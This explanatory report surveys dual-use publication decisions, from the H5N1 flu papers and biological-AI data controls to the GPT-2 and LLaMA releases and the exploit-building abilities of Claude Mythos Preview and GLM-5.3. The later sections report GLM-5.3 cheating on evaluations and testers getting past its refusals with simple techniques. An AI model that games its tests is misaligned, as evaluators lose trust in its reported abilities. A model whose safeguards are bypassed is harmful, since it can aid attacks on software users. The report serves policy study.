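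Withholding the details also threatened the supply of virus samples. In 2011, WHO's member states had adopted an agreement under which countries share flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits from research on them. Some of those countries might have seen redaction as a breach of the agreement and stopped sending samples, which would have made it harder for everyone to detect a natural pandemic early.

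Redaction could not have kept the findings secret. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Some participants in Geneva added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details because the methods were already widely used. This argument is strongest for experts. The Congressional Research Service notes that published methods can also help people who lack the skill to devise an experiment themselves. Redaction might have slowed those people, even if it did not stop a leading virologist.

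### The vote in March

NIH asked Kawaoka and Fouchier to revise their manuscripts to include the clarifications they had given in Geneva. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, questioned both researchers and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

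In January the board's members had written that one team's virus remained highly pathogenic while spreading between mammals. In March, however, the majority concluded that the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the information would not enable misuse in the near term. New evidence about how H5N1 was evolving in nature made knowing the specific mutations seem more useful for surveillance. Members also worried that withholding the mutations would damage international cooperation.

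The board did not explain how much each reason counted, and some of the evidence was secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vote would have gone the same way without the practical problems of redaction. One of the dissenters wrote to NIH that a flawed process had produced flawed decisions. The majority left open the possibility of withholding other papers, saying that a paper with enough information to build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne would need further consideration.

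*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. *Nature* had commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors said that in future they would not consider removing key details from papers or limiting them to selected readers.

American officials could only make requests, but the Dutch government told Fouchier that European rules on technology with both civilian and military uses required him to get an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether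 such a paper needs a licence. The American encryption cases also ended without settling how far export law applies to publication.

### The arguments for publishing and for withholding

Supporters of full publication expected it to help surveillance most directly. Each of the five genetic changes Fouchier's group identified had already appeared separately in natural H5N1 viruses. Laboratories that knew the list could look for strains accumulating these changes, and health officials could use the same information to choose strains for vaccine stockpiles. Other scientists also need the methods to check a result.

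Some experts doubted that surveillance was good enough to make use of the list of mutations. Watching for known mutations could also lead laboratories to miss a different set with the same effect, and Kawaoka himself suggested looking for the traits that mutations produce. These points weaken the case for publishing every detail but do not eliminate it, because researchers still need examples of dangerous mutations to learn which traits matter.

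Those who favoured withholding worried that a detailed paper could help a hostile group and encourage more laboratories to repeat the work, with some chance of a virus escaping from each. Even laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens have had accidental releases. A pandemic would harm far more people than most research mistakes, so even a small chance of one could outweigh substantial benefits.

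According to the Congressional Research Service, most experts on both sides accepted that another flu pandemic would come and that this research added some risk. They disagreed mainly about how likely each outcome was, and nobody had an accepted method for estimating the probabilities. A journal that withheld details could always release them later, but it could not undo publication if the pessimists proved right. Waiting would have done little harm if no dangerous strain emerged in the meantime, but a lot if one did.

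### Three other publication decisions

The NSABB had faced a similar question in 2005. Researchers had completed the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, and others had used it to reconstruct the virus. The newly formed board reviewed the work shortly before publication and supported publishing it. *Nature* and *Science* published the papers that October. Anyone could then read the sequence, and researchers used it to study why the virus had been so deadly.

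Withholding details worked better in 2013, when scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers because they knew of no antitoxin that would neutralise the toxin. They wanted to withhold the sequence, few people had it, and the rest of the report made sense without it. None of this had been true of the H5N1 papers. But withholding the sequence made it harder for others to check the discovery. Later work found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The sequence eventually became public.

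In January 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper in *PLOS ONE* on making horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would make smallpox easier to recreate. By then the researchers had finished the experiment, described it to WHO and discussed it with journalists. A committee at the journal reviewed the paper for dual-use risks and approved it. Rejecting it would have kept some details from readers but could not have hidden that the method worked. A check on the DNA order would have been an earlier chance to intervene, and it would also apply to someone who did not want to publish.

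### US controls in 2026

The United States now relies much more on controls over funding, laboratories and materials than on controls over papers:

| Point of control | Main US rule in late 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | No federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Federal agencies, grant recipients and their institutions |
| Laboratories | Select Agent rules for listed pathogens and toxins | Any laboratory that holds them |
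| DNA orders | Purchases only from certified suppliers, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding |
| Publication | Optional extra review by journals | Nobody in general, though classification or funding terms can restrict authors |
| Exports | Licences for some biological materials and technical information, with an exemption for fundamental research | Exporters |

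The funding rules grew out of the H5N1 dispute. In March 2012, a day before the NSABB's second meeting, the government issued a policy requiring agencies to review their projects for seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed agents and classed ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of which involved influenza. If a project's risks were too great, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

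In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2012 policy and its successors. It bans federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, which makes a pathogen more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. These are almost the same seven ways as in 2012, including making a pathogen more transmissible or changing which species it can infect, but they now apply to any biological agent, not only listed ones. Before a project that might produce such a result can receive funding, a new independent body must review it. The Kawaoka and Fouchier experiments would almost certainly need that review today, and the government might refuse to fund them.

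The policy leaves most decisions about publication to journals, whose editors "could consider" stricter review of such papers. But it directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, and funders can set conditions on how researchers share their results. The policy does not ban purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern, but it applies if the researchers then plan to make the organism in a laboratory. A group of government officials will monitor work that combines biology and AI.

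Under NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already flagged stay on hold until it issues detailed guidance, due in November, and the review body is in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the policy defines the banned categories so broadly that it will hamper the response to outbreaks. Some scientists who support tighter rules also found the wording vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Vague wording matters more under a ban than under the old reviews, because a cautious institution may drop a useful project to avoid losing its funding.

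The Select Agent rules govern who may hold a pathogen and how safely they keep it, whether or not the government pays for the research. Federal inspectors had already been overseeing the H5N1 experiments under these rules, but the rules did not settle whether anyone should publish the results.

Rules on DNA orders deal with people who have the information but not the material. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that government guidance on screening these orders was voluntary when it first appeared in 2010. A policy of 5 November 2026 now requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says these suppliers must verify customers, screen every order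 of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

A private buyer can still use a supplier that does not screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole US market, but neither has passed. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, also cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who pointed out that the policy does not cover many benchtop machines already in use. Even so, suppliers that want federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the US market could likewise spread screening abroad. A DNA supplier's check works equally well whether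 the customer learned what to order from a paper, a hosted model or an open-weight one.

### Restricting data used to train biological AI

A reader of the H5N1 papers would still have needed considerable skill to use them. An AI model can supply some of that skill, for example by answering follow-up questions or explaining why a step failed. Specialised biological models can also propose new sequences or predict a mutation's effects, which no paper can. Neither kind of model can supply a laboratory or the materials. But someone who could not act on a paper alone may be able to do more with a model's help, so a decision to publish data also affects what future models can do.

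This has led some researchers to propose controls on the data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, rely on early experiments with two biological models. ESM3, which designs proteins, performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. Evo 2 works with whole genomes, and its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. It then did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans. Developers of language models filter training data for similar reasons.

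Some members of the same group then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would evade immunity. The experiment is further evidence that the training data matter. It also shows that leaving data out of an open-weight model is a weak safeguard if users can find the data elsewhere and train the model on them.

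Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, each with stricter access than the one before:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
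| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance and the strictest monitoring |

New results like those of Kawaoka and Fouchier would probably fall into level 4. For levels 3 and 4, approved scientists would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure computer system. They could bring their code and analyse the data there, but take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. These systems offer the kind of vetted access that the experts in Geneva could not create in a few weeks, but nobody has shown that they work for training large AI models. The system would need expensive, secure computing power, and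 Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund it so that small laboratories can take part.

They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules that would also cover privately funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. These protections matter because applicants to NIH's existing committees for access to human genetic data have waited months and complained of arbitrary decisions. The board would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, to protect disease surveillance. That answers part of the case for openness, but laboratories looking for the first signs of an outbreak would need access before the exemption applied.

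The proposal covers only newly created data. This makes it more practical, because nobody can recall viral sequences that are already in public databases. But it also limits how much the ESM3 and Evo 2 results can support the proposal, because those experiments tested the effect of leaving out existing sequences. The upper levels rest mainly on the assumption that models need laboratory measurements of each mutation's effects to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and reproduce, and that their levels would need revision if this approach proves powerful enough. If models do need laboratory measurements, restricting new ones could work for some time, because producing them takes money and expertise that copying a file does not.

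Data controls could make it safer to release biological models openly, because users would find it harder to add the missing knowledge. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to take a model's weights out of the secure system if it was trained on the most hazardous data. Other countries with major biology laboratories would need similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

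## GPT-2 and LLaMA: an early staged release and an early leak

When OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it pointed to biotechnology as a field with long experience of debating responsible publication. It published the model in four steps over nine months, which introduced *staged release* to AI. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone put them online about a week later. Both models are far weaker than those of 2026, but their releases were early tests of how long a developer can keep a model from the public when outsiders can build their own or pass on a copy.

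### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. Given a few opening lines, it could write several coherent paragraphs, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate the production of abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

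Shevlane's thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on anonymous interviews with OpenAI staff to trace how the worry grew. One senior employee recalled sitting in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, and being shocked at how good it had become. The same employee said the decision was partly symbolic, because staff wanted AI researchers to get used to holding models back before it really mattered. OpenAI also felt some urgency because Google researchers had described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related design in January 2019, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish in the normal way.

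In its February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again in six months but did not set out a sequence of releases. In May it published the next size of GPT-2 and began to use the term "staged release", meaning the gradual release of a family of models with time to evaluate the effects of each. Before each release it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with the model, looked for signs of misuse, and estimated how soon others would publish something similar. In May, for example, it judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to release.

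Four universities and institutes studied the larger models before the public could. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the sizes:

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI took the small gain at the last step as a reason to release the full model. But the fear in February had been about volume as well as quality, and ratings of single articles are weak evidence of what happens when one person can produce thousands of them. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. They did not show that any group had used it this way.

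Detecting GPT-2's output proved difficult. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the one it had by November caught about 95% of text from the largest model. To see why such high accuracy matters, suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so most of the posts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

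By the final release, OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence of misuse. This was weak reassurance, because the company could not observe what people did with downloaded weights and spammers had no reason to disclose their use of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Students build their own

OpenAI knew from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own versions.

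One of the people who replicated GPT-2 was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In June he announced that he had trained a full-size version and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google gave him computing time that he valued at around $43,000. A call with OpenAI did not change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that a norm of caution would matter for later models. This persuaded him to keep the weights private.

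Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Addendum* he reported a perplexity of 43.79 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, against 18.67 for GPT-2. He guessed that his model wrote worse than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI but had to guess at training details. He thought the faults would be easy to fix.

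Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, they published a full-size model whose test results mostly fell between those of OpenAI's two largest versions. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the computing cost at about $50,000 and stressed that the students had never worked on language modelling before. They had adapted code from Grover, a similar model that researchers in Seattle had built to study fake news. The $50,000 covers a single training run. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the whole project used $500,000 of free computing from Google, much of it wasted because the first of their ten attempts was the best. Google had a commercial reason to help, since such projects advertised its chips. Gokaslan also thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a model for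 under $10,000.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and the Grover team released its largest model. CTRL's users could choose a writing style, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. This control removed one of the limitations critics had cited when they called GPT-2 harmless.

Shevlane estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. The Brown model appeared just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. For the remaining eleven weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, withholding it hardly hindered anyone who wanted a text generator for spam. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to test staged release completely, though the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the rival models had contributed to the decision to publish.

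### The argument over holding back

Many researchers saw the February announcement as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and some of them tried GPT-2 before other scientists could. GPT-2 was new in its ability to write long, coherent text, but one critic focused on its score on a standard test, joking that lowering the record perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48 had apparently made the model dangerous. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly warn about a powerful new ability without also claiming credit for it, so researchers would have been suspicious whatever OpenAI's motives were.

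Outside commentators also disagreed. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for release but didn't claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to consider how people would misuse their models.

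The complaint that OpenAI had shut out academics was more damaging, because it concerned whether the delay could work. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a restricted interface to one of the smaller unreleased models. The group built its own model instead, and its code later helped the Brown students, who had also wanted to study GPT-2 and failed to get access. In May, OpenAI published large samples of text from all four sizes, so outsiders could work on detection without the weights. But they could not fine-tune the larger models to see how a determined spammer might evade a detector. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, later suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, and added that such a board could reassure auditors who fear losing access after an unflattering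 result.

OpenAI's main defence was that the AI community would eventually need rules for publishing risky work and should start practising. Several companies followed its lead. Hugging Face, then a small chatbot developer, held back its larger model until OpenAI released one. The Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for OpenAI, although it thought the danger was exaggerated. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. The senior OpenAI employee said NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity, but this account is second-hand, and the employee had an interest in the experiment's success. University researchers were harder to coordinate because they work in hundreds of institutions and build their careers on publishing.

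The other defence of the delay was that it gave people time to study detection. Useful work did appear during those months, but the Grover team produced some of the best of it by training its own model, so the delay deserves only part of the credit. The students who replicated GPT-2 also produced a useful dataset. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month.

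### LLaMA's restricted access and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It reviewed researchers' applications for access case by case and gave successful applicants the weights themselves.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly by torrent, which lets users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. One user went to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub and asked the company to add the torrent link there. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to GitHub and other sites. The requests could get links and download tools taken down, but not the copies people already had.

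Cheap derivatives appeared almost at once. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model and spent less than $600. Alpaca was academic work of the kind Meta had intended to allow, so it did not depend on the leak. But Stanford published its data and training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

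In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta to demand an explanation. In the letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they said that the vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the model was now "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". In July Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, more openly, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

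### Later stages and trusted recipients

OpenAI could have ended its staged release of GPT-2 before publishing the largest model. In August 2019 it said that a partner's finding, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to publish the largest one. It could not recall the three smaller models or prevent others from training a full-size one, but few people had the weights of its own largest model at that point. Meta had no later stage to cancel because it had given LLaMA's first recipients all the weights at once.

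Giving weights to many outsiders is fragile even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose each of n recipients leaks the files with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is 0.4% with four recipients and 63% with a thousand. These numbers are invented, and recipients differ in practice, but vetting has to be much stricter to make up for a long list of recipients. OpenAI avoided much of this risk by having few partners and giving some of them only an interface to the larger models. But this excluded Zellers and the Brown students, which led them to build their own models.

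A staged release can also break down if weights meant for a later stage leak early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered it as a hosted model in 2022 and intended to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked after 12 days.

GPT-2's release tested whether labs would wait for one another, and how long a training cost of tens of thousands of dollars would delay a copy. It was a poor test of whether delay prevents harm, since OpenAI found no misuse even after comparable models were public. The cost barrier has since nearly disappeared for the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could now train on rented hardware for $20, as Willison (2024) notes in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, drew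 a comparison with financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

LLaMA's research licence failed to contain the model's weights, which leaked within days of being shared with many people. LLaMA could not carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, so the leak could not show how much damage would follow if a really dangerous model leaked. Developers faced that risk in 2026, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing and the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

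## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: a restricted ability becomes downloadable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it regarded as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's makers never intended, such as reading private files or taking over a server. Anthropic did not put the model on sale but gave access, through Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that defend important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests of exploit building, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

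GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, had published the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, while a US order kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on long autonomous tasks, at roughly half the running cost. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could run such a model privately and use it at many stages of an attack.

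On Friday 14 August, Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, as the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. After that, Z.ai could verify users only on its own servers.

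### What defenders did with the time

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone confirms it, the software's maintainers write a fix and users install it. The total does not show how many of the vulnerabilities had gone through all three steps when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

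The time that repairs take matters a great deal over such a short period. Defenders had Mythos Preview for about 143 days before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Suppose that they found flaws at a steady pace throughout, and that each flaw took r days to repair on users' machines. The share repaired in time is then

1 − r / 143.

If r is 30 days, 79% of the flaws (7,900 out of 10,000) are fixed before the weights are released. If r is 90 days, 37% (3,700) are fixed by then. These repair times are invented, but the longer one seems plausible, since maintainers of the PHP programming language spent months in 2026 dealing with a pair of serious flaws. On the same assumptions, cutting r from 90 days to 30 protects as many people as keeping the weights private for another 286 days.

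The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term *preparation time* for the period when defenders have an ability that is not yet openly available. In this case, defenders benefited very unequally. Glasswing's partners could search their own code with Mythos Preview, while other organisations had to wait for fixes to reach the software they used. A company that wrote its own software and had no access to the model gained little from the restriction except a few months with fewer well-equipped attackers.

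GLM-5.3 gave these excluded defenders a tool they could use. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that it used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. They included flaws in operating systems and browsers, and some were about 40 years old. Both companies were using these totals to advertise their models, and a raw count is a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws were. Still, old flaws in heavily used software suggest that human reviewers had missed a lot. Fasano and colleagues criticized the release but accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders, and Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to defend its own systems.

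### How far open-weight models lag behind

To measure capability lag, testers give open and closed models the same tasks. They then find the closed model that scored about as well as the new open one and count the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports this lag for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, but not for GLM-5.3.

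AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 narrow tasks, each covering a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a web application. Eighteen were suitable for people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

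The second kind of test was a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without help. AISI's main example imitates a company with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stopped because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

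Other testers reached similar but not identical figures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July 2026. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in *Open-weight models*.

| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro on narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
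| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on cyber tests | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on all its tests | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |

Part of the disagreement arises because leading developers release a major model only every few months, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The lag is four months if testers judge GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6, but seven if they judge it slightly weaker and compare it with Opus 4.5 instead. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore reflects a difference of about one Claude version.

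Results also depend on the choice of tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber tasks than in general, whereas Epoch AI's figures show the opposite. The two measure different things. CAISI matched a single model in the summer, while Epoch AI's general figure averages several months and combines many benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's cyber figure also dates from October, after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

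All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models that were already out, and the next gap could be longer or shorter. AISI measured lags of six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by the summer of 2026. AISI cautioned that this did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3 then came close in less than five months. In modeling release decisions, Commey had assumed that sophisticated adversaries would wait a little over a year on average for a substitute.

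An attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with a cheaper model. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost roughly $85 with either version of Opus. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat the publicly available Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a working exploit for a given vulnerability, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In Z.ai's timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in the first two hours and 25 more in the next four, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and then 66 more. Z.ai published these results itself, but it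 had little reason to invent results that show its model well behind a competitor's.

Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for an open-weight model. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A Japanese government institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading closed ones. Counting an attack as completed after a single success is a generous standard, but it is appropriate here because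 an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly failed to follow its instructions. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, refers to these separate evaluations. A model that breaks the rules of a test can score higher than its ability warrants, so a high score on any single benchmark calls for some caution.

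In Anthropic's tests of the safeguards, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks. They succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the method. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it chose both the techniques and the comparison. It also knows its own defences well and could have prepared its classifiers for these techniques. The results are therefore weaker evidence that Claude's safeguards are strong than that GLM-5.3's are weak.

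Testers with no competing product found similar results in related models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. AISI's testers met almost no obstacles in the open-weight models they examined. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less harshly, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

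The exact percentage matters little for a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals altogether. It matters more for people without that skill and for those who use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai or another hosting company. Those companies could add their own filters and monitoring, so a hosted copy has weak safeguards only if the company chooses not to strengthen them.

### The Firefox experiment

In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack software that millions of people use. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the researchers tested whether the model could turn such fixes into working attacks in the meantime. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out. They ran the tests in an offline copy of the real environment and allowed up to 48 hours.

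*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit could have let an attacker steal private files from a user who merely visited a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building the environment.

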